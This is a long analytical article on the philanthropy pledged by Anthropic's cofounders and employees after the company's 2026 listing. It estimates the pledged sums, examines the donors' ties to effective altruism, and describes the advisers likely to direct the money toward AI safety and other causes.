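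The $112 billion figure is slightly too high because it counts some stock options as shares, without subtracting what the cofounders must pay to exercise them. The options make up only about 1 percent of each holding. Anthropic also listed all seven cofounders as sellers in the offering, so some of the pledged wealth may already be cash, but its October filing didn't give amounts.

The share price matters far more. Anthropic's shares fell from $111.50 at the open on 19 November to $87.64 at the close on 23 November, reducing the pledge's value by about $32 billion in three trading days. That is 17 times what Manifund expects all the AI safety funders on its list to give in 2026.

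The seven hold almost identical stakes, so at the listing price each has pledged between $15 billion and $16 billion and would keep about $4 billion. Giving away 80% of a fortune is exceptionally generous, but it would not make any of them poor, which is one more reason to think they could fulfill the pledge.

### The cofounders' ties to effective altruism

The cofounders differ much more in their ties to the movement than in their wealth.

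| Cofounder | Role at Anthropic | Shares | Documented ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6m | Early GiveWell donor; Giving What We Can pledge; former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4m | Married to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3m | Giving What We Can pledge |
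| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4m | Talked about effective charity with Dario Amodei as a student |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2m | No individual tie documented |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8m | No individual tie documented |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9m | No individual tie documented |

Dario Amodei's ties to effective altruism are older than the Centre for Effective Altruism. He began donating to organisations in poor countries in 2006 and found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. In 2010, while he was a physics student at Princeton, GiveWell published his guest post *My donation for 2009*, in which he explained how he had chosen where to give $10,000.

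He had narrowed the choice to VillageReach, which improved the delivery of vaccines to children, and Stop TB, which supplied governments with tuberculosis drugs. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach prevented an infant's death for about $545 and that Stop TB prevented a death for between $150 and $750. Amodei judged an adult's death to be two or three times as bad as an infant's, which made Stop TB look two or three times as cost-effective. He chose VillageReach anyway. He thought complicated projects go wrong by default, and VillageReach's work involved fewer steps that could fail. He also wanted to show other charities that careful work attracts money. Toby Ord, who had just helped launch Giving What We Can, disputed in the comments on the post that an adult's death was worse.

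This is good evidence about how Amodei makes decisions. He had several long conversations with GiveWell's staff and relied on their research, but he applied his own values and gave the cost-effectiveness figures less weight than his own judgement of which charity would deliver. If he still works this way, he would get much of his information from the effective altruist network but make his own decisions. But he was then choosing between two charities for a $10,000 donation, and as a chief executive with $16 billion to give away, he can't study every grant so closely.

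Amodei's ties to effective altruism grew closer after that. GiveWell's notes (2012) record a conversation with him and seven other people, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who both became well-known AI safety researchers. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He and Christiano later advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions while sharing a house with Karnofsky, who ran the organization.

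Daniela Amodei, one of the seven cofounders who have pledged to give away most of their wealth, is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded the field's largest funder. Their 2017 wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism", according to Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety strategy, Fortune (2025) reported. He also has a financial stake in the company, since Amodei's shareholding in the prospectus includes about 264,500 stock options and stock units that belong to him.

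None of the other five has publicly documented ties as close as these. Clark signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Kaplan met Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students, and he recalled that they once spent a car ride to a fellowship event discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good. "We had so much largesse to, sort of, disperse," he joked in 2025, as quoted by Pollard. The story shows an early interest in the movement's central question but doesn't establish a link with its institutions.

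News coverage of the pledge doesn't connect Brown, McCandlish or Olah individually to effective altruism through a giving pledge, a marriage or a job. This is weak evidence that they are distant from the movement, because reporters have concentrated on the Amodeis. Shultz relays a New York Times report that other cofounders showed a strong interest in effective altruism when they lived together in a San Francisco house, but does not name them. Together, the three have pledged about $48 billion, more than 40 percent of the total, and outsiders know very little about how they want to use it.

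### Why Ben Mann is not one of the seven

Some reports also count Ben Mann as a cofounder. He helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with the others, and has worked at Anthropic since its founding. In 2019 he published a blog post, "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". None of the seven cofounders is known for stating an allegiance to effective altruism so plainly.

Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether Ben Mann is a cofounder. It called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened an office in Singapore in October 2026. Less than two weeks later, it said in a footnote to the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder but that its other references to co-founders do not include him. Dina reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026) that he does not belong to the company through which the founders vote. A spokesperson said it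 was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Dario Amodei had said in 2024 that there were seven cofounders, and the video in which the pledge first came up also featured seven.

The difference matters when using Mann's post as evidence about the pledge. He may well be rich and may have his own plans to give, but Anthropic did not disclose his stake, and the $112 billion doesn't include it. Without him, the evidence that the cofounders belong to the effective altruist network consists mostly of the Amodeis' personal ties and two signatures of the Giving What We Can pledge.

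### The Amodeis' distance from the movement

Both Amodeis now avoid calling themselves effective altruists. In a July 2023 New York Times podcast interview, Dario Amodei said he did not consider himself one, but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was a bit outdated. A photo caption in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who "now denies any link". The caption paraphrases him, so he may have denied only a current affiliation, as Stock reported. A denial of any link would be hard to reconcile with his brother-in-law's career.

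Shultz, a critic of effective altruism, thinks the Amodei siblings are hiding their beliefs. In Shultz's view, Bankman-Fried made the movement look like a sham, and the siblings were shrewd to disown it while keeping its ideas. Shultz points to the 2010 blog post, the wedding website, and Anthropic's encouragement of staff to donate their shares. The blog post and website are fair evidence, but the encouragement is much weaker, because many companies with no interest in effective altruism match their employees' gifts. Shultz also finds Amodei's comparison of adult and infant deaths distasteful, but that comparison favoured the charity Amodei turned down.

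Some effective altruists have been at least as critical. They found it dishonest for someone married to Karnofsky to suggest that she knew little about the movement, and worried that a company that is not fully truthful about something so easy to check might do the same when more is at stake. They also felt that Anthropic had benefited from the movement's recruits, ideas and early investors without acknowledging it, which gives others less reason to offer such support in future.

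A more charitable reading is that the Amodeis are describing a real change. When Dario Amodei wrote his post in 2010, he was interested in vaccines and tuberculosis, and the movement did not yet have its name or its central organisation. Someone who liked GiveWell at 26 needn't accept everything effective altruists have believed since, and marrying one of the movement's leaders doesn't oblige anyone to adopt his label. Journalists also tend to pick the most awkward sentence from a long interview.

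The Amodeis also disagree with many effective altruists about whether to build AI as powerful as Anthropic's. Some of the company's fiercest opponents come from the movement and believe that nobody should, while the cofounders have spent nearly six years doing so. This disagreement could easily affect their giving. For example, MIRI campaigns for an international halt that would stop Anthropic's main work, so it is hard to imagine the cofounders supporting MIRI as Tallinn does.

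Dario Amodei's 2023 statement is easy to believe because he rejected the effective altruist label while admitting sympathy for the movement. Daniela Amodei's remark that she was not the expert on effective altruism is much harder to defend. All of these statements came after FTX collapsed, so none is strong evidence of independence from the movement. Tallinn and Buterin both spoke more warmly of it than the Amodeis do now, though neither had the Amodeis' personal ties to the head of its largest funder, who had lived with Dario and married Daniela.

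### What they might fund, and what they have given

The cofounders have said very little about which causes they favour. Dario Amodei's essay of January 2026 is the fullest statement, and it is mostly about inequality. Fore reported that he was worried about wealth becoming concentrated enough to break society. He pointed out that Elon Musk, then worth almost $700 billion, was already richer than John D. Rockefeller had been at the height of the Gilded Age, even though most of AI's effect on the economy was still to come. He argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve the problem, and he regretted that many of them, especially in technology, had come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He mentioned the cofounders' pledge in this context.

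That should make AI safety groups cautious about counting on the money. The only causes Amodei has publicly tied to his own giving are health in poor countries and the economic effects of AI, and either could absorb the whole $112 billion. Still, the essay also warned about other dangers from AI, and all seven cofounders work on the technology, so it would be surprising if they gave nothing to make it safer.

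Even a small share of the pledge would add substantially to AI safety funding. If the cofounders gave 5 percent of it to the field in equal instalments over ten years, that would be $560 million a year at the listing price, more than half of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Half of one percent would be $56 million a year, still more than SFF recommended in its whole 2025 round. The field's future income therefore depends at least as much on which causes the cofounders choose as on Anthropic's share price.

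Cofounder Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, according to Lichtenberg. He no longer owns them, although he still votes them under agreements with the funds. At the listing price they were worth about $382 million, slightly more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. They were less than 2 percent of his shares, so he is still far from giving away 80 percent of his wealth. Because he used donor-advised funds, outsiders can't tell whether any of this money has reached a working charity, let alone an AI safety group.

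US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that at least one of the cofounders would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children, Pollard reported. Such a gift would fit Amodei's concern about inequality, and it might also please an administration with power over Anthropic's business. It would not look much like effective altruism, which generally favours the world's poorest people over American children.

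Some of the most useful AI safety groups could not take the cofounders' money. METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives. Such rules protect a group's independence but leave it reliant on donors like Coefficient, even if the cofounders prove generous and sincere. The cofounders could help indirectly by funding other kinds of work, which would free some of Coefficient's money for groups like METR.

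Nobody has announced who will choose the cofounders' grants. Their giving would look very different if each of the seven set up a foundation with its own staff than if they all relied on the same advisers. Karnofsky is an obvious person for the Amodeis to consult, because he spent more than a decade building organisations that decide where rich people's money should go. If they both follow his advice, the view of philanthropy that already guides most of the field's money would also guide roughly $32 billion from the two of them. However, he has left Coefficient and might not choose the same grants as its present staff.

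### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and put 846.8 million of its own shares into it. These made up 5 percent of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The fund is separate from the cofounders' pledge, and other shareholders bear most of its cost, since the cofounders own only about a tenth of the company. It is also separate from the programme in which Anthropic adds to the shares its employees donate, which excludes the cofounders.

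Anthropic says its board has the option to add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline. If that baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come when the shares reach $124.50. The company would then be worth about $2.25 trillion and the extra shares about $45 billion.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have moved from one part of Anthropic to another. It is not yet a charity in any ordinary sense. The spending and disclosure rules for private foundations don't apply to a company's subsidiary. Anthropic has set no timetable for payments, though it has promised more details in the coming months about how it will run the fund.

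The recipients are just as uncertain. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic said in its announcement that it "might explore" large donations to traditional non-profits or direct payments to specific groups of people, and gave the effects of AI on workers as an example. Direct payments could use up the money quickly. $70 billion divided equally among the roughly 340 million people in the United States would come to about $200 each.

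The company's other recent commitments suggest similar priorities. Canelakes lists $200 million for studying and responding to AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places people early in their careers at non-profits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first recipients of the Bay Area money are a food bank, two groups that help homeless people, and a firefighters' toy drive, which few effective altruists would have chosen. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This political spending is the only one of the four commitments that has much to do with AI safety.

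Control of the fund can be traced to people with ties to effective altruism, at least until Anthropic publishes the fund's rules. The company's directors control its subsidiaries, and both Amodeis sit on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint most of the other directors. In early 2025, its three members were the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported. The trust's membership can change, and its members do not pick grants. But if Anthropic asks its board to approve the fund's largest gifts, people whom the effective altruist network helped to choose could have a say over another $70 billion.

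## Anthropic employees and the company's matching of donated shares

Anthropic's employees have pledged about 240 million shares to charity, roughly as many as one cofounder owns, and the company is adding more than twice that number. Together, these shares were worth about $66 billion at the listing price. The seven cofounders have promised more, but they can still back out. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the employee programme, so more than 2,000 people may choose where its money goes.

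### How the match works

Anthropic has an equity match for employees who give shares to a charity or a donor-advised fund, and its terms depend on when the employee joined. For people who joined by the end of 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for each one they donate, on up to half of their holding. For people who joined later, it adds one share for each, on up to a quarter. Canelakes found both rates in plan documents that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. The seven cofounders cannot take part.

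Suppose two employees each donate $1 million of shares.

| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's donation | $1m | $1m |
| Anthropic's match | $3m | $1m |
| Total for charity | $4m | $2m |
| Holding needed for a full match | $2m | $4m |
| Most that someone with a $4m holding can send to charity, counting only matched gifts | $8m | $2m |

The caps widen the gap between the two groups. An early employee with $4 million in shares can donate $2 million, and Anthropic will add $6 million. Charities then receive $8 million, twice the value of her original holding, and she keeps $2 million. A later employee with the same holding can get a match on only $1 million.

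Early employees also tend to hold shares worth far more. Suppose Anthropic gives two recruits $300,000 of shares each, one when the company is worth $6 billion and the other when it is worth $380 billion, as it was in February 2026. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, and ignoring dilution, the first recruit has $75 million and the second has $1.2 million. If both give up to their caps, charities receive $150 million from the first recruit's donation and the company's match, and $600,000 from the second's.

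Taxes make the offer more attractive. Someone who sells shares that cost her almost nothing owes tax on nearly the full price, but she owes none if she donates them. If the tax would have taken a third, an early employee who donates $1 million of shares gives up about $670,000, and charities receive $4 million with the company's match. The tax deduction for the donation lowers her cost further. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism would take that deal, so the high participation rate is weak evidence of employees' ties to the movement.

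According to Pollard, Anthropic matches donations with Class N shares. These have no votes, but according to Anthropic's prospectus they generally convert to ordinary voting shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Holding the shares therefore gives a charity no say in how Anthropic operates, but the charity should be able to sell them for the same price as ordinary shares.

The match causes a problem for charities such as METR that refuse money from AI companies and their executives. An ordinary Anthropic engineer is not an executive, but when an early employee uses the match, Anthropic itself supplies three quarters of the gift. If the gift goes through a donor-advised fund, the charity may not know who the donor is or that most of the money came from Anthropic.

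### What the match costs other shareholders

Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the financial figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before its listing included a large non-cash expense for its giving. The expense is non-cash because Anthropic gives its own shares rather than money, so it has as much cash to spend on research as before.

Shareholders pay through dilution instead. TechCrunch's estimate of the match, which Canelakes reports, works out to about 558 million shares. If Anthropic added that many to the 16.9 billion it had at the end of June, a 1 percent stake would fall to 0.97 percent. Part of this dilution may have happened already, because the 16.9 billion includes shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued.

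At the listing price, 558 million shares are worth about $46 billion, more than half of the $81.3 billion raised in the offering. An accounting charge may differ from that sum because it covers only one period's donations, valued at the share price at the time. People who had no part in choosing the charities bear most of the cost. Tallinn, as an early investor, pays for a small part of his fellow donors' gifts.

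### How large the pool is

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of shares, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion. It used a share price of about $95, from early in the stock's first day of trading. Dividing by that price gives 242 million pledged shares and 558 million matching shares, or 800 million in total.

| Share price | Employees' pledges | Anthropic's match | Total |
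|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (listing price) | $20bn | $46bn | $66bn |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $21bn | $49bn | $70bn |
| $95 (TechCrunch's estimate) | $23bn | $53bn | $76bn |
| $111.50 (opening price on 19 November) | $27bn | $62bn | $89bn |

Every $10 change in the share price adds or removes $8 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

Another way to estimate the employees' donations and the match is to start with the roughly 20 percent of its shares that Anthropic says are committed to public benefit, then subtract the Public Benefit Fund and the cofounders' pledge.

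| | Share of the company | Number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| All commitments | 20% | 3.39bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | −5% | −0.85bn |
| 80 percent of the cofounders' shares | −8% | −1.35bn |
| Employees' pledges and the match | 7% | 1.19bn |

The remainder is worth about $99 billion at the listing price, 1.5 times TechCrunch's estimate. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's 20 percent and the fund's 5 percent are both percentages of the same 16.9 billion shares, that the 20 percent includes the cofounders' entire revocable pledge, and that it covers no other commitments. The remainder may also include matching shares that Anthropic has reserved for donations nobody has pledged yet.

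TechCrunch's lower figure is probably more accurate, because any rounding error in "roughly 20 percent" carries over in full to the remainder, and each percentage point is worth $14 billion. The two methods would agree if the true total were 17.7 percent, which a company might well round to 20.

If half of the 5,300 employees take part, participants have pledged an average of about $7.6 million each at the listing price. Few are likely to be close to that average, because a small number of early employees must have pledged tens of millions each, while many recent recruits have pledged much less.

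### When the money can arrive

Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days from 18 November 2026. It would end by 17 May 2027, but could end sooner, once Anthropic has reported its first-quarter results. Pollard found that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

Some shares become available earlier. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) took the following dates from the prospectus.

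| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day after the prospectus | Up to 315m, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the cofounders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303m |
| 5 January 2027 | 303m |
| 19 January 2027 | 353m |
| 2 February 2027 | 353m |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7bn |
| About every two weeks after each set of results | Further batches |

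Only the first row is mainly about people who have worked for Anthropic. The later batches may include investors' shares as well as employees', so the table doesn't contradict Pollard. Employees could make some donations this winter but will probably have to wait until spring to make the large ones.

Recent recruits may wait longer because employees usually earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting. Someone who joined in 2025 may own only part of what Anthropic has promised. The earliest money will therefore come disproportionately from people who joined early.

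Money that goes into donor-advised funds may take much longer to reach charities, because tax law encourages donors to fill these accounts quickly but gives them no similar reason to choose a charity quickly. An employee who sells many shares in 2027, for example, can deduct her contribution to offset some of her unusually high income that year. The funds' sponsors could receive billions of dollars in 2027 and still hold most of it in 2030.

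People who work with donors disagree about how soon the money will reach charities. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund sponsor Daffy, told Pollard that he expects this younger generation to give faster than earlier ones, and that people working in AI "are giving now". His company benefits when AI workers open accounts, though he may also see how they give before anyone else does. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, warned that having charitable money doesn't make it easy to spend well. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks the sense of danger around AI should make these donors give more urgently, but said that few technology executives have given away everything they meant to.

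Some employees could sell shares without waiting for the listing because Anthropic had earlier arranged private sales, including one with buyers lined up for $6 billion of shares. A few may therefore have been giving substantial sums for some time.

The donated shares should be much easier to sell than Buterin's tokens. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, slightly more than the 800 million in the employees' pool, so sponsors could sell the pool over several months without running out of buyers. But they will be competing with other sellers. MarketWatch counts about 15.5 billion shares under lock-up and similar agreements, and its columnist, the fund manager Michael Kramer, argues that the extra supply may push the price down over the next year. If he is right, a sponsor that sells early will have more to give than one that waits.

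### How many employees have ties to effective altruism

AFP says many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. Woo says something similar about AI researchers in general in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*. Both claims are plausible, but "many" could mean 50 people or 2,000.

The best available count is still from Transformer, which reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026. That is about 0.6 percent of the company's November staff, but the share was higher when they registered because the company was smaller.

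The count probably misses most of the employees with ties to the movement. It covers one conference in one city, and people who already have friends throughout the movement have little need to attend. People who have dropped the effective altruist label would also be less likely to register. But a few of the 30 may have gone to recruit staff or out of curiosity.

According to Transformer, Anthropic had more than twice as many registrants as the four rival laboratories combined, although those laboratories together employ more people. Anthropic's staff are therefore much more likely than others in the industry to take part in the movement, even if only a small minority do.

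Public giving pledges identify individuals more reliably. Someone who signs the Giving What We Can pledge makes a lasting commitment under their own name, and Ben Mann made his position clear in a 2019 blog post. But the equity match lets employees commit much more than a tenth of their income without signing anything public. An engineer who has already put half her shares into a donor-advised fund might see no reason to sign a public pledge too.

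Holden Karnofsky has said that many of Anthropic's employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community. He knows both groups unusually well, but he probably knows the well-connected employees best, which could make them seem more typical than they are. The AI safety community also includes people outside effective altruism, such as some rationalists and academics. His remark is therefore better evidence of whom employees might ask for advice than of what they believe.

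All of this evidence is consistent with a few hundred employees, or 5 to 10 percent of the staff, having real ties to the effective altruist network. That is far more than registered for the conference and far fewer than use the match. This estimate is a guess, and a survey of employees could easily prove it wrong.

### Whether the earliest employees are the best connected

The proportion of employees with ties to effective altruism matters less than the proportion of the money they control. TechCrunch's totals allow a rough estimate of how much comes from early staff. If early employees supply a fraction *p* of the pledged shares, Anthropic adds an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, shares for each one pledged. Dividing the $53 billion match by the $23 billion pledged gives an average of about 2.3, so early employees supply about 65% of the pledged shares.

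Early employees have therefore pledged about 65 percent of the shares. Because they also get the better match, their donations account for about 79 percent of the pool with the match included, or $52 billion at the listing price. Both of TechCrunch's totals are rounded, and it may have had to guess the mix of early and later staff. If the match were $50 billion instead of $53 billion, early employees' share of the pool would fall to 74 percent.

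The next table shows how much of the pool people with ties to the network would control under three invented assumptions.

| Part of early employees' money held by people with ties | Part of later employees' money held by people with ties | Part of the whole pool they control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 25% |
| 60% | 5% | 48% |

Early employees are likely to have closer ties to effective altruism than later hires. In 2021 and 2022, few people outside effective altruist and AI safety circles had heard of Anthropic, so the company probably found many of its recruits there. Its job board advertised the three-for-one match in 2022, which would have especially appealed to applicants who already planned to give away much of their income. By late 2026, Anthropic was one of the best-known companies in the world, and people had many other reasons to apply.

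But some of the best-connected employees arrived after the generous terms ended. Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, for instance, both joined in 2025, so on the standard terms they would get only one matching share for each share they donate. Their moves show the company was still hiring from the movement's core after 2024, though two prominent people are weak evidence about the thousands of others who joined in the same period.

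Early employees have also had the longest time to change their minds. Someone who joined in 2021 because she was worried about AI has spent five years helping to build it. Like the cofounders, she may be unwilling to support groups that want to stop her employer's main work.

The middle row of the table seems the most reasonable guess. On that estimate, people with ties to the network would have about $16 billion. They could also influence how their colleagues give. An early engineer with $75 million and no experience of philanthropy may seek advice from a colleague who has been thinking about it since university, and that colleague is more likely than most to be an effective altruist.

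### Political donations and other visible giving

Little is publicly known about what employees have given so far, because donor-advised funds conceal who recommended each grant and few employees have a reason to announce their donations. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research into wild animal welfare, told Pollard that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees.

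Political donations are easier to trace. American federal campaigns must report the name, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, and the Federal Election Commission puts these reports online. Anyone can therefore search for donors who list Anthropic as their employer and see which candidates they gave to.

Employees' campaign donations can be evidence of their priorities because the company doesn't match them. The match doesn't apply because charities, including the sponsors of donor-advised funds, may not support candidates. An early employee who gives $1,000 to a campaign could instead have donated $1,000 of shares, and charity would have received $4,000 with the match. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also rules out lobbying and political giving with the shares in its Public Benefit Fund.

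But campaign records are a poor test of ties to effective altruism. An employee might support a candidate who favours AI regulation because of the movement's arguments, because of what she has seen at work, or because she agrees with the candidate about housing. If her husband makes the donation, the record won't list her employer. Advocacy non-profits generally don't have to name their donors, so employees' gifts to them wouldn't appear in the records. The $40 million that Anthropic gave Public First Action was company money, so it isn't evidence of what individual employees want.

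The sums are also small. In the 2026 elections, one person could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. If 100 employees gave the maximum to one candidate, the total would be $700,000, which could matter a great deal in a House race but is only about 0.001 percent of the employees' pool. Committees that spend independently of candidates can accept unlimited amounts, so a few rich employees could have much more political influence through them.

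### Forecasts of where the money will go

Predictions about which causes employees will support come mostly from people who hope to receive the money. Shorb expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and thinks mid-sized donors will be especially important. Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. Woo thinks the charities preparing for this windfall may differ greatly from those that gained from earlier ones, because effective altruists favour causes that mainstream philanthropy overlooks, such as the welfare of shrimp and wild animals.

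Some organisations have already made financial decisions based on their forecasts. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for similar work in future. If other donors will soon pay for the best global health programmes, it makes sense for Coefficient to spend faster now. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has prepared for growth by raising investment for a supply of mobile phones, which cost about $15 each and which recipients need to get the payments. GiveDirectly's president, Nick Allardice, described himself as cautiously optimistic and said he couldn't predict what would happen.

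The largest forecast covers the whole industry. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. That figure reflects what people say they will give, and it covers every cause, from universities to food banks.

AI safety groups want to know what share of the pool employees will pay out each year and what share of that money will go to AI safety, but nobody can yet forecast either well. The scenarios below value the pool at $66 billion, based on the listing price, and ignore investment gains.

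| Part of payments that goes to AI safety | If employees pay out 5% of the pool in the first year | If they pay out 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $170m | $660m |
| 15% | $500m | $2.0bn |
| 40% | $1.3bn | $5.3bn |

Manifund expects the AI safety funders on its list to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026. In the lowest scenario, Anthropic's employees would add less than a tenth to that. In the highest scenario, they would give almost three times as much as everyone else combined, and the field would struggle to spend it.

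The highest scenario is unlikely in 2027 because of the lock-up and the work of choosing grants. But employees may well favour AI safety more than the cofounders will, judging by the cofounders' public statements. Employees work on AI every day, many know people at the organisations that need money, and they don't have a chief executive's reasons to please the government or the public. A single early employee with $150 million in a donor-advised fund could make a large difference to a small field. She could fund a $10-million-a-year research group for 15 years, possibly without her name becoming public.

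## Advisers and pooled funds that guide new donors

An early Anthropic employee with $150 million in a donor-advised fund, a demanding job and no experience choosing grants will probably ask for help. Most organisations that offer such help on AI safety grew out of effective altruism or the rationalist community, and several share staff or funders.

### From shares to grants

The employee first donates shares to her fund, and Anthropic adds a matching donation. She chooses recipients later. A colleague may introduce her to an adviser, who asks how much she wants to give and which problems worry her. Once she settles on causes, she has four options.

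| Option | What the donor decides | What other people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choose alone | Every grant | Nothing formally, though friends and public lists may guide her |
| Take recommendations | Yes or no to each proposal | Which groups she hears about |
| Join a pooled fund | The subject and the amount | Every grant |
| Hire staff | Whom to hire, and any grant she wants to review | Most of the research and the shortlist |

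Longview Philanthropy, one of the largest advisers, describes in *Grantmaking* how it chooses projects to recommend to donors. Its staff draw up a long list of projects from their own research and their contacts. They investigate the most promising ones, asking what would happen without the grant and how the project might fail. If at least two staff members think a project is exceptional, Longview sends donors a written report with numerical predictions and the strongest argument against funding it.

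A donor who reads these reports carefully can turn down anything she dislikes, but she will probably never hear of a group that didn't impress two people at Longview, so some of the choices have already been made for her. If she gives to one of Longview's funds instead, the staff make the remaining decisions too. She may even have let Longview choose her cause without noticing, because its grant programmes cover AI and nuclear weapons, and an adviser with other specialities would have shown her other problems.

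A new donor would have more control if she hired her own staff, but few people have worked as AI safety grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that there were 30 to 60 in the world. An experienced recruit would very likely come from one of the organisations she wanted to be independent of.

### The main services

| Service | Who runs it | Smallest gift | Money moved |
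|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Alexander Berger; Joe Huston leads its advice to donors | $250,000 a year | Over $200m from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, for all causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | Simran Dhaliwal | $1m a year for advice; $100,000 for its private funds | Over $75m in 2025 |
| Astralis Foundation | A team of 12 in Britain, Sweden and the US | By arrangement | Over $60m in 2026 by August |
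| Lightcone Commons | Oliver Habryka | A reasonable chance of giving $50,000 in a round | About $45m expected in its first round |
| EA Funds | Loïc Watine; Lowe Lundin leads its AI fund | None | Just under $35m through its Long-Term Future Fund since 2017 |

Coefficient is the largest of these. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it had more than doubled the money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures, to about a fifth of its total. AI safety probably received only a small part of this. In March 2026 Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors in recent years for global health and wellbeing, but mentioned no such sum for AI. At the end of October, just before Anthropic's listing, it appointed Huston to expand its advice to major philanthropists.

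The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018. Dhaliwal, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, first encountered the idea of using evidence to do the most good at a Giving What We Can talk in Oxford, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Many of Longview's senior staff have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Coefficient helps fund Longview. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records a $15.2 million grant towards its operating costs. The EA Forum's entry *Longview Philanthropy* also lists several individual backers, including Justin Rockefeller.

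Longview's cumulative AI grants rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, according to the July edition of Manifund's bulletin. One or two very rich clients could account for the increase. Donors give most of the money by approving Longview's recommendations, and much less comes from funds that its staff control. Longview reports that its Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations.

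Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and focuses on AI safety in Europe and Asia, including China. In March, Transformer expected it to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, but Manifund found that it refuses money from the major AI companies and their staff. This policy is unusual among these services and means Astralis cannot serve the employee with $150 million.

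EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and accepts donations of any size. In August 2026 it announced that it was replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants, with a Transformative AI Fund run by a full-time team. The new fund started with about $1 million and will rarely make grants above $300,000. It suits donors who want to back new projects, but it could not absorb a large share of an early employee's fortune.

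Habryka, who also runs the organisation behind LessWrong, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses a version of SFF's S-process to spend several donors' money together. Donors pay a fee of 5 percent on top of their grants, and 2 percentage points of that go to the evaluators.

Two other advisers serve a wider range of donors. Members of Founders Pledge, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to donate part of what they make when they sell their companies. The Effective Institutions Project says it advises several major donors, and it covers global health, democracy and peace as well as AI safety. Neither appears in Manifund's table of 13 AI safety funders, so the sums they send to the field are either small or hard to trace.

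### Routes that began outside effective altruism

Daffy, one of the companies that manage donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, did not come out of effective altruism. It mainly makes giving easier, rather than helping donors choose charities. Account holders can recommend a grant to an AI safety charity as easily as to a food bank, but they need to have the charity in mind already. Donors who support AI safety through Daffy may therefore get advice from Longview or a colleague, or choose without any advice.

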